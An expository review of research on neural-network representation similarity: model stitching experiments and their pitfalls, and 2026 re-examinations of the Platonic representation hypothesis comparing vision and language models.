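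Both errors are mean squared errors. Ã is the error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's activations from the sender's. κ is the largest factor by which the receiver's late layers can magnify a difference between two sets of activations.

The proof uses that best linear map as the stitching layer. The root-mean-square difference between its output and the receiver's normal activations is √Ã, and the late layers magnify this difference by at most κ. The square root of the stitched network's error is therefore at most κ√Ã larger than the square root of the receiver's own error.

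Suppose the receiver's error is 0.04 and Ã is 0.01. If κ is 1, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. If κ is 10, the bound rises to (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44, which guarantees very little. A deep stack of layers can have a large κ because each layer may magnify the previous layer's output.

Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound by kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. But Ã is what a linear regression leaves unexplained, which isn't the same as CKA. In the earlier example of two networks that share one strong direction and differ in 99 faint ones, CKA is 0.99, yet regression explains only half the variance. If the receiver's late layers relied on the faint directions, stitching would fail despite the high CKA.

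A small Ã guarantees good stitching if κ is moderate, but stitching can also work well when Ã is large. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues found this in practice in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), where they stitched pairs of image classifiers that differed only by seed and compared two ways of choosing the stitching layer. Direct matching makes the layer's output as close as possible to the receiver's normal activations, as in the proof. Task-loss matching trains the layer so that the whole stitched network gives the right answers. In ResNet-20, task-loss matching almost fully preserved accuracy, while direct matching caused it to collapse at several layers.

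In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing. They trained that layer to lower the CKA between its output and the normal activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for their ordinary stitched ResNets, and accuracy hardly changed. The late layers worked well with activations arranged quite differently from those they were trained on.

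Insulla and colleagues also prove that when only one linear layer of the receiver follows the stitch, the stitched error equals the error of the best linear readout from the sender. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the stitching layer can compensate for whatever the receiver's last layer does. Stitching just before the final classifier is therefore a linear probe of the sender and provides almost no information about the receiver.

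### Late layers in place of early ones

Bansal and colleagues stitched only corresponding layers, such as the fifth layer of one network to the fifth of another. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. They trained 16 small ResNets of different designs, with 10 to 18 layers, to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. The stitching layer also resized the grids where they differed in size.

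The researchers expected each layer to have one counterpart, or a few neighbouring ones. Instead, a sender layer worked in place of nearly every receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth. The stitched network was accurate even when a layer near the end of the sender fed a layer near the start of the receiver. Stitching an early sender layer to a late receiver layer usually failed. When either network was untrained, accuracy was low for most combinations, so the high accuracy was not due to an overly powerful stitching layer.

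If stitching measures similarity, this result would mean that a classifier's last layers are similar to almost all of its layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. The late layers may preserve what the receiver's early layers need, either because networks keep more detail than researchers assume or because information about the category is enough. Alternatively, the stitching layer may find artificial activations that happen to produce the right answers. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's normal ones. The distance was typically larger than with a layer trained to match the normal activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

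Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, obtained clearer evidence. They trained separate networks to distinguish a layer's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images, then applied these detectors to stitched activations. After task-loss matching, the stitched networks were accurate, but the detectors could usually tell their activations from normal ones, in many cases perfectly. Training sometimes moved the activations out of their normal range even when they stitched a layer to itself and started with a stitching layer that changed nothing.

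### Colours, birdsong and random noise

The late layers in these experiments came from networks trained on the same task with the same images. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, instead stitched networks that relied on different information. They began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit. Both the shape and the colour identified the digit, so a network could solve the task with either.

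To control which cue a network used, they trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, so that only shape was useful, and another on the same kind of images labelled by background colour. They then stitched the colour network's early layers into the shape network, using images in which shape and colour agreed. The stitched network classified 99.9% of these images correctly, compared with 97.8% for the intact shape network.

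The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a sender trained on plain patches of colour to a 99% accurate receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer on coloured patches, with each colour assigned to a digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, although the images contained no digits.

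They then replaced the sender with random numbers. For each category, they drew one random vector and added noise to it many times to make a cluster of examples. The shape network classified these clusters successfully. They repeated the experiment with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using 1,000 clusters, one for each category, and also tested several pairs of trained networks. The percentages below are accuracies at four of their six stitching points.

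| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final classifier | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters into ImageNet network | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Texture-biased network into shape-biased network | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Shape-biased network into texture-biased network | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

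The target is the accuracy the stitched network must reach to count as compatible. In most rows, it is the intact receiver's accuracy on its own task, which is a stricter standard than its accuracy on the sender's data. The birdsong receiver had learned to identify ten species from spectrograms, or pictures of sound. Smith and colleagues trained the stitching layer to assign ten kinds of photograph to those ten outputs. The texture-biased network was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and the shape-biased network had learned from repainted photographs whose texture no longer indicated the category.

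The photographs reached the birdsong network's target only when stitched in just before the final classifier. The stitched network there is a linear probe of the sender, so this result provides little evidence about compatibility. The random-cluster result is more informative because it succeeded from the third point onwards, with several nonlinear blocks of the receiver still in use.

Smith and colleagues also moved away from the original use of stitching, in which both networks and the stitching layer share one task. Only their first experiment, with the colour and shape networks, stayed close to that setting. They acknowledge the change and say they altered the data to rule out leaked information. The first experiment alone proves that two networks can be compatible while relying on different cues.

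### Why separable clusters are enough

A good classifier gathers the images of each category into a cluster in its late layers. The stitching layer only has to move each of the sender's clusters to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer, whichever features the sender used to form the clusters.

Suppose that all zeros in a dataset are red and all ones are green. A colour network represents every red image as (1, 0) and every green image as (0, 1). The late layers of a shape network output "zero" for activations near (4, 1) and "one" for activations near (1, 5). The stitching layer can use the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 5), which turns (1, 0) into (4, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 5). The stitched network then classifies every image correctly. The shape network's late layers receive activations close to their usual ones, but these encode only colour.

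If we swap the two rows of the matrix, the network answers "one" for red images and "zero" for green ones. Smith and colleagues did something similar with networks trained on digits. They stitched each network to itself and shifted the labels by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8. The stitching worked well in the later layers. A network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet its activations for a 7 could take the place of those for an 8.

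More generally, a linear layer with a constant term can send ten cluster centres to any ten places, provided the centres span at least nine dimensions. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom, because it must use the same matrix at every position in the grid. This may be one reason the random clusters failed at the earliest points in the ImageNet network, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have helped.

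If clusters explain the success, then increasing the noise around each cluster's centre should reduce it. When Smith and colleagues did this, accuracy on a digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop was small, so the result supports the explanation but isn't a strong test of it.

The same mechanism could explain the results of Hernandez and colleagues. Late layers have well-separated clusters, which a stitching layer can convert into input that almost any layer of the receiver can use. Early layers don't separate the categories well, and a receiver with few layers left can't compensate. The mechanism also offers a simpler explanation of the negative penalties. A sender trained on more images separates the categories better, so it should improve the stitched network even if it hasn't learned a better version of the receiver's features.

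Smith and colleagues found other evidence against using negative penalties to rank networks. Early layers from the shape network improved a network trained on plain colours, and early layers from that colour network improved the shape network. If negative penalties ranked networks, each of these two would have to be better than the other. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5% on the images in which shape and colour agreed, so the stitching layer did more than align two representations.

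The untrained control can detect some of these false successes. Coloured patches remain in separate clusters after passing through an untrained network, and Smith and colleagues found that such a network could also be stitched into the grey-digit receiver with 100% accuracy. The control would therefore have revealed that successful stitching on these images was not evidence of similar learning. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, untrained senders stitched less well than trained ones at late layers, so the low penalties there do depend on what the sender has learned. But the control can't show whether the sender and receiver have learned the same thing, because training on any useful cue will produce separable clusters.

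### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity propose replacing task-loss matching with direct matching, in which the stitching layer has to reproduce the receiver's normal activations and so can't produce unusual ones that give the right answers. They tested both methods on ten ResNets and ten Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They first checked whether each layer was most similar to itself within a network, then used Kornblith and colleagues' test of whether each layer matches its counterpart in another network. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

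| Method | Itself: ResNet | Itself: Transformer | Counterpart: ResNet | Counterpart: Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

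Under task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. Near-ties may exaggerate this failure, because if nearly every combination preserves almost all of the accuracy, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. But a score that hardly distinguishes between layers is still a poor measure of similarity.

Direct matching passed the first test perfectly, and when it produced an accurate stitched network, the detectors classified the activations as normal. It also did well on functional benchmarks like those Ding and colleagues had designed. But it penalises every difference in the activations, even those that don't affect the receiver's answers, so it hides some of the convergence that stitching was supposed to reveal.

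Direct matching also doesn't solve the problem of different cues. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) tested it on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary photographs and one with photographs containing a coloured pixel that revealed the category. The second network performed barely above chance when the pixel was absent. Yet direct matching, like the other methods they tried, still rated the two networks as similar in the deep layers. A likely reason is that most of the variation in a classifier's deep layers lies between categories. Moving each category's cluster of activations to the receiver's cluster for that category therefore reproduces most of the variation in the receiver's activations, whatever cue the sender used.

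### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega argue that a single stitching result can't establish functional similarity, because information can be lost in one direction. Consider the input and output of one layer in a network. The layer itself converts its input into its output perfectly, but nothing can reverse the process if the layer has discarded information that the task requires. They therefore define a score that takes the worse of the two directions:

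score = min(accuracy of A stitched into B / accuracy of B, accuracy of B stitched into A / accuracy of A)

In their comparisons of image networks, the two directions often gave similar results but in many cases differed considerably. They also prove that training a stitching layer in the usual way estimates how much usable information about the answer is in the receiver's representation but missing from the sender's. "Usable" means usable by the stitching layers the researchers allow, together with the receiver's late layers.

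This score would correct the main anomaly Hernandez and colleagues found. A late layer works in place of an early one, but not the other way around, so the minimum is low.

Comparing stitched accuracy with the intact receiver's accuracy would not separate the colour and shape networks. When Smith and colleagues stitched them before the first block, accuracy was 99.9% with the colour network as sender and 100% with the shape network as sender. The intact receivers scored 97.8% and 100%, so the lower of the two ratios of stitched to intact accuracy is 1.00. This is correct by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, because both representations contain the same information about the answer on images where shape and colour always agree. Showing that the networks represent the same features of the image requires a different test.

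### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues designed such a test around differences between images that the sender ignores. A network that responds only to colour produces the same activations for two images of the same colour, even if only one contains a digit, whereas a network that responds to shape produces different activations for them. Ordinary stitching can't expose this difference between the networks if each colour always appears with the same shape in the data.

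Their method, invariance-aware stitching, creates images for which the disagreement matters:

1. Take a training image and record the sender's activations at the chosen layer.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender produces almost the same activations. The result may look nothing like the original.
3. Show the new image to the intact receiver and record its response.
4. Train the stitching layer so that the stitched network reproduces this response. Repeat for all the training images.
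5. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its probabilities agree with those of the intact receiver.

Suppose the sender responds only to colour and the original image shows a three on a red background. The new image might be a red field without a digit, and a network that responds to shape would give an arbitrary answer to it. The stitching layer would learn to reproduce that answer for red and fail on ordinary images of threes. If both networks respond to the same features, the new image contains those features, and the stitching layer learns a mapping that also works on ordinary images.

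The researchers stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 network: the receiver itself, a network with a different seed, a self-supervised network and the network that relied on a coloured pixel. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four. With the new method, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it soon dropped to chance for the pixel network.

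Poor synthetic images could have caused these drops, so Athanasiadis and colleagues also trained stitching layers to predict the original labels of those images instead of the receiver's responses. The results resembled those of ordinary stitching. The synthetic images had therefore kept the information the sender used, and the drops came from the receiver's different responses.

Invariance-aware stitching also greatly reduced, and often eliminated, another kind of false success. The researchers added coloured pixels, which neither network had seen in training, to the images used for stitching. In ordinary stitching, the new layer learned to exploit these pixels.

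However, the test may be too strict for some purposes. Athanasiadis and colleagues compared ordinary networks with robust ones, trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. With ordinary stitching, the two kinds seemed compatible on unaltered photographs, but the new method revealed clear differences. It showed the greatest similarity between pairs of robust networks. Earlier studies had found that ordinary networks differ in which changes they ignore, and robust training reduces these differences.

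A low score between ordinary networks may thus partly reflect how they respond to synthetic images that never occur in practice. Such a score could understate how similarly the networks represent natural photographs, though their disagreement about unusual images is relevant to whether they have learned the same concept of a cat. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of functional similarity could settle which method is right. They tested only image classifiers and stitched only corresponding layers.

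### What success and failure can establish

A successful stitch supports only the conclusion that, on the data tested, the sender's activations contain enough information for the task, in a form that a simple layer and the receiver's late layers can use. *KLAS* (2026), which stitches networks together to balance accuracy against the amount of computation, interprets success this way and allows that the representations may differ in geometry. For such practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether the networks have converged on similar representations.

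Successful stitching alone does not show that two networks detect the same features or that their layers play the same role. The low penalties Bansal and colleagues found across different seeds and training methods are therefore weaker evidence than they thought. Wentworth and Lorell cite successful grafting of networks as evidence that internal concepts converge, and the same objection may apply if those grafts depend on a layer trained in the same way. Success is stronger evidence at layers where an untrained sender fails and where a linear probe of the sender is much less accurate than the stitched network. In that case, the receiver's late layers must be doing more than reading off clusters that are already separate. The two networks could still be using different cues, and ruling that out requires data in which the cues disagree, or a method such as invariance-aware stitching.

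A failed stitch can understate how much two networks share, because training may not find a stitching layer that works. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitching layers from random starting points and 50 from the direct-matching solution. Most did about equally well, but some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the direct-matching starts gave consistently good results. Smith and colleagues got accuracies from 40% to 80% for one combination of random clusters and receiver, depending on the starting point. Stitching also fails when the sender is bad at the task, which is probably why the shape-biased network couldn't replace the early layers of the ImageNet classifier.

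The theorem by Insulla and colleagues justifies one conclusion when stitching fails. If even the direct-matching layer gives a large error, then no linear map can predict the receiver's activations well from the sender's, unless the receiver's late layers are very sensitive to small differences. Suppose the receiver's squared error is 0.04 and the stitched error is 0.64. The difference between their square roots is 0.6, so Ã is at least 0.36 if κ is 1. If κ is 10, Ã is only guaranteed to be at least 0.0036, so a tiny mismatch could have caused the failure.

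Balogh and Jelasity reject task-loss matching as a measure of similarity, but they consider it suitable as evidence that two representations are *not* functionally similar. Because it succeeds so easily, a failure is notable if the same procedure works for a pair that should be compatible, such as two networks that differ only by seed. Even then, the failure only shows that the representations cannot be matched with that type of stitching layer. For example, a 1×1 convolution would fail on a network whose grid positions were shuffled, even though shuffling loses no information.

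## Convergence between vision and language models under stricter tests

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that vision models will come to resemble language models as well as other vision models. The comparison with language models is a harder test, because a photograph and its caption share no pixels or words that could make two untrained networks agree. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that the resemblance grows as language models improve. Three groups re-examined the evidence in 2026, and each reached a different conclusion about what the models share.

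### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. They ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models, so that each row of the two matrices belonged to one picture and its caption. Each comparison had four steps:

1. In every layer, represent a picture by the vector of its class token, a special token that summarises the image, and represent a caption by the average of its token vectors.
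2. Cap extreme activations and scale every vector to length 1.
3. Compute mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers, one from each model.
4. Report the highest score.

They plotted these scores against how well each language model predicted web text. The scores rose roughly in a straight line, up to the 0.16 mentioned earlier, and better vision models also scored higher. Language models more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

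The highest scores came from CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with captions, and they fell after further training to classify images. Because CLIP learned from language, its resemblance to language models isn't evidence of independent convergence. DINOv2 is a better test of that because it was trained on images without captions.

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that the models that could solve more tasks were more alike. But 49 of the 78 were small ResNets, nearly all trained on different collections of realistic or synthetic images, while the rest included large Transformers. The weak models may have differed from each other because of their training data rather than because they were weak.

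The trend between vision and language depends on some choices in the procedure. Representing a caption by its last token instead of the average over its tokens gave no strong signal. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. To see why, Huh and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as they made the neighbourhoods smaller. Switching to a new score after another has shown little is risky because some score will usually show a trend by chance. However, later work found the same trend with several neighbourhood scores.

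Huh and colleagues also tested the effect of caption length by having a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of another set of pictures to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher scores, which fits their suggestion that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) on the same 1,024 pictures and captions. They calibrated the scores by shuffling the captions, then measured how closely the raw and calibrated scores followed the language models' ranking by ability.

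| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Mutual kNN (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA restricted to the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes figures cover only the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 model, because that score takes much longer to calibrate. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence was largely an effect of models getting wider and deeper, while the convergence of neighbourhoods is real. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to agree on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. They consider this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same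 geometry must have the same neighbourhoods.

The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much. A score that rose linearly with ability, but only from 0.50 to 0.52, would have a correlation of 1. Huh and colleagues based their argument on mutual kNN, so calibration mostly removed a trend that they hadn't relied on. Calibration matters more for other studies that used CKA.

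It's also unclear whether calibration removes the global trend completely. A correlation of 0.45 could reflect a remaining trend, but the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Unbiased CKA provides the clearest evidence that no trend remains.

The mutual kNN result is a weaker test than it appears. The score's chance level is about 0.01 for models of any width, so calibration could hardly have changed the trend. Gröger and colleagues have ruled out chance as an explanation, but what the models share could still be quite simple.

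The same pattern appeared in a comparison of language models with VideoMAE, a family of video models, on 1,024 clips. Calibrated CKA didn't rise with language ability, while mutual kNN rose only for the two largest video models. This suggests that the smaller video models limited the agreement.

### More candidates, closer neighbours

With only 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains just two pictures of cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in both models, because there is no better match. In a collection with thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption that names the same make. Both neighbours are reasonable, but the two models would no longer agree on which input is closest.

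Koepke and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by keeping the original 1,024 pictures as queries and enlarging the pool of candidate neighbours. They used up to a million pictures from Wikipedia and 15 million from a large web collection, and tried to remove near-duplicates. The neighbours became closer. For DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 with 1,024 candidates to 0.91 with a million. For OpenLLaMA, the language model in the main comparison, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

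Agreement between the two models fell sharply.

| Mutual kNN, DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Any two models are less likely to find the same neighbours among millions of candidates, so the comparison needs a control. When Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same type, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the pool grew. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the highest scores, but DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder, which were trained with different methods, also held up much better than pairs of vision and language models.

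The fall in similarity between vision and language models persisted with larger models, with other model families, and when the layers were chosen again at each pool size. It also persisted when Koepke and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia captions with generated descriptions of about 500 words, although the descriptions raised the scores overall. Language models showed the same fall when compared with a video model and an audio model on pools of up to 100,000 items.

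When k was kept at 1% of the candidates as the pool grew, the scores stayed level. The original test used the nearest 10 of 1,024, which is also about 1%, and Koepke and colleagues conclude that it measured agreement on broad categories. With a million candidates, the trend with language ability nearly disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000, which is 1% of the pool.

Despite the fall in score, the models must still agree on some distinctions much finer than broad categories. A score of 0.135 is 14 times the chance level for 1,024 candidates, whereas 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million. Suppose the models agreed only on categories that each covered a fourteenth of the pool, and their choices of neighbours within a category were independent. They would score about 0.14 with 1,024 candidates but only about 0.00001 with 15 million. The measured score of 0.008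 is hundreds of times higher than that.

Near-duplicates may explain much of this excess. In the examples Koepke and colleagues examined, most matches that remained in the larger pools were copies their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. They also argue that the ratio to chance is the wrong measure for the Platonic hypothesis, because identical representations would agree on neighbours at every scale. This is a fair objection to the claim that models already share one representation, but a weaker one to the claim that they are slowly moving towards one.

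### Newer language models

If better language models resemble vision models more, models released since 2024 should continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models with the original 1,024 pictures. They fitted a line to the older models' scores and checked how well it predicted the scores of models that beat the strongest older model on at least one benchmark.

They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average score. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −0.58 and −1.75, so the squared errors were 1.6 to 2.8 times as large as those from guessing the average. The newer models' similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off while their test results kept improving.

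Leaving out the models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning made the fit worse, with R² between −1.34 and −5.11, even though such training might have improved the test results without changing how the models represent captions.

The trend did partly continue when they measured ability by how well models predicted Wikipedia text (R² of 0.49) or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense (R² of 0.30). Predicting text is closest to the measure in Huh and colleagues' main plot, so the original trend has weakened but not vanished. Whether it has levelled off depends on how language models' capability is measured.

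The comparison also held the vision side fixed, although the hypothesis concerns what happens when vision and language models both improve. If DINOv2 lacks some of the structure that better models would share, language models can't keep growing more similar to it. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes this explanation less likely, but Koepke and colleagues didn't test newer vision models alongside newer language models.

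### Several captions for one picture

The original data pair each picture with only one caption, although many captions fit any picture and many pictures fit any caption. Koepke and colleagues examined this with a dataset that has 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each written prompt. Mutual kNN fell as they added captions or pictures.

The fall is mostly due to a defect in the score. Suppose 12 pictures illustrate one prompt, and a vision model correctly represents them all as very similar. The ten nearest neighbours of each picture can then all come from the other 11. But the prompt occurs only once among the texts, so its ten nearest neighbours in the language model must all be other prompts. The two lists may have nothing in common, even though neither model is wrong.

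When Koepke and colleagues counted any retrieved item from the right source as a match, even if it wasn't the exact picture or caption, the scores still fell. They stayed stable only with a version of the metric that merges repeated items and includes everything within a fixed distance of the query, however many items that is. This shows that mutual kNN can understate agreement in realistic data. Unlike the fall in the larger pools, this fall isn't evidence that the models organise the world differently.

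### How alike two models of the same type are

A score of 0.16 or 0.55 is easier to interpret next to the score of two good models that receive the same type of input, which Koepke and colleagues call the ceiling. They measured the ceiling on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 labelled classes, with generated captions of various lengths for the language models. All the scores were calibrated.

The RSA score was about 0.95 for two vision models from the same family and about 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Similarity between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the vision ceiling in RSA, but 83–92% in CKA. One would expect this gap because CKA emphasizes the strongest components.

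To confirm this, Koepke and colleagues kept only the strongest few principal components of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA and recomputed the scores. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. CKA barely changed, because those three components made up 80% of the weight in its score, although they accounted for only 27% and 31% of the two models' variance. RSA peaked at three components in nearly all comparisons with 12 language models.

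Restoring the remaining components lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models. So these components contain structure that models of the same type largely share, but that differs between vision and language models.

Missing information in the captions doesn't fully explain the difference. Longer captions raised agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Language models given the same captions agreed closely with one another at every length.

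The ceilings may be somewhat too high for this purpose. Two vision models receive identical pixels, and even untrained networks look alike when they receive the same inputs. A vision model and a language model receive different inputs, so some of the gap could reflect similarity that learning didn't produce. Comparing untrained models of the same type would show how much.

Koepke and colleagues' figures only partly fit their summary that vision and language models agree on categories but disagree on the details within them. When they compared only photographs of the same class, the similarity between vision and language models was 77–85% of the vision ceiling. When they averaged each class into a single point, RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the similarity between two vision models, then, vision and language models differ about as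 much on categories as on the details within them.

The much lower figure of 51–58% comes from ranking the distances between all pairs of photographs, and in a set with 1,000 classes, nearly all pairs combine photographs from different classes. The models seem to differ most in how an individual photograph relates to photographs of other things. One model may place a picture of a dog on a sofa closer to pictures of living rooms than the other does, even if both place dogs near wolves.

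### Shared links and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted mutual kNN, which depends only on which inputs are neighbours, with scores such as CKA, which use numerical similarities between all inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this contrast changes both the scale of the comparison, from local to global, and whether the size of the distances matters.

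To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores the size of distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length. The tree is built by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking each pair that isn't already connected through other links. With n inputs, the tree is complete after n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

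Suppose two models place five words on a line:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Position in model B | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Model A's tree links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, car–truck and finally cat–car, which joins the animals to the vehicles. Model B's tree links car–truck, cat–dog, dog–wolf and finally wolf–truck. The trees share two of four links, so the tree score is 0.50. Mutual kNN with k = 1 is 0.60, because three of the five items (the wolf, the car and the truck) have the same nearest neighbour in both models.

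You et al. computed both scores for the same 204 pairs of models and the same 1,024 pictures and captions. After calibration, every pair scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models converge globally as well as locally on which inputs are linked.

The tree score is less global than this conclusion implies. If no two distances are equal, the tree contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. A link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the links in any tree are of this kind. Two models that matched only on nearest neighbours would therefore score well. Counting only the other links, such as the one that joins the animals to the vehicles, would test global structure better.

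You and colleagues then required the distances to match too. They divided each model's distances by its own 90th percentile, so that overall scale wouldn't matter, and gave every shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

The weight is 1 when the distances are equal and falls when they differ. A smaller value of the strictness parameter τ makes it fall faster. The table shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and how much of the two scores remained on average.

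| τ | Weight with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

On average, the local and global scores fell almost in parallel, but at stricter settings fewer pairs of models stayed above chance on the tree score than on the neighbour score. At τ = 0.001, 85.3% of pairs stayed above chance on the tree score and all did on the neighbour score. At τ = 0.0001, the shares were 40.2% and 89.7%. You et al. got similar results with cosine similarity, with distances adjusted to the local shape of the data, and with 143 pairs of video and language models. They conclude that models converge on relations much more than on distances.

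As You and colleagues acknowledge, scores inevitably fall at stricter settings because no two models have exactly equal distances. The figures suggest that the distances on shared links are fairly similar. If the mismatches average about 16% and follow an exponential distribution on a logarithmic scale, with small ones more common than large ones, the neighbour score should retain 86%, 38% and 5.9% at the three settings, which almost exactly matches their results. The real mismatch may be larger, since they chose the best pair of layers again at each setting.

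The better evidence is that model size also predicted the scores less well as τ became smaller, even by rank correlation, which doesn't depend on how large the scores are. Part of this decline could be noise, because at the strictest settings a link counts only if its two distances match almost exactly. Running the same test on two vision models would help show how strict a requirement is reasonable.

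Gröger and colleagues had also concluded that models don't agree on local distances, but their test was weaker. They computed CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel (bandwidth 0.1) and found that it was no higher than chance for most pairs of models. This kernel has the same weakness as the narrow one in the two-cube test. If the vectors have length 1, as in the original procedure, even a typical nearest neighbour in DINOv2, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, gets a kernel value of about 2 in a billion, so the test could hardly have detected any agreement on distances.

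### Where the three readings conflict

Gröger and colleagues say that vision and language models share local neighbourhoods, Koepke and colleagues say that they share coarse categories, and You and colleagues say that they share relations but not distances. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. On the original data, Gröger and colleagues call the nearest 10 of 1,024 pictures a local neighbourhood, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because it makes up 1% of the collection. Both groups find real agreement between models at this scale, and both find that it rises with language ability.

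They do disagree about finer scales. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend was clearest for the smallest neighbourhoods they tried and concluded that the improvement is concentrated at the finest level. But with 1,024 pictures, they couldn't examine neighbourhoods much smaller than 1% of the set.

| Size of the neighbourhood | Does agreement rise with language ability? |
|---|---|
| 10% of the candidates (100 of 1,024) | Yes, but it levels off for larger models |
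| 1% (10 of 1,024, or 10,000 of a million) | Yes |
| 0.001% (10 of a million) | Hardly at all |

On this evidence, better language models overlap more with vision models in neighbourhoods of moderate size, but not in the closest matches. Koepke and colleagues are right that this falls well short of a shared representation.

Gröger and colleagues found little convergence in CKA after calibration, while Koepke and colleagues found calibrated CKA close to the ceiling. These findings seem to conflict too, but the first is about whether the score rises with ability and the second is about how high it is. If even the weaker language models share the few strongest components with vision models, CKA will be high for all of them and have little room to rise.

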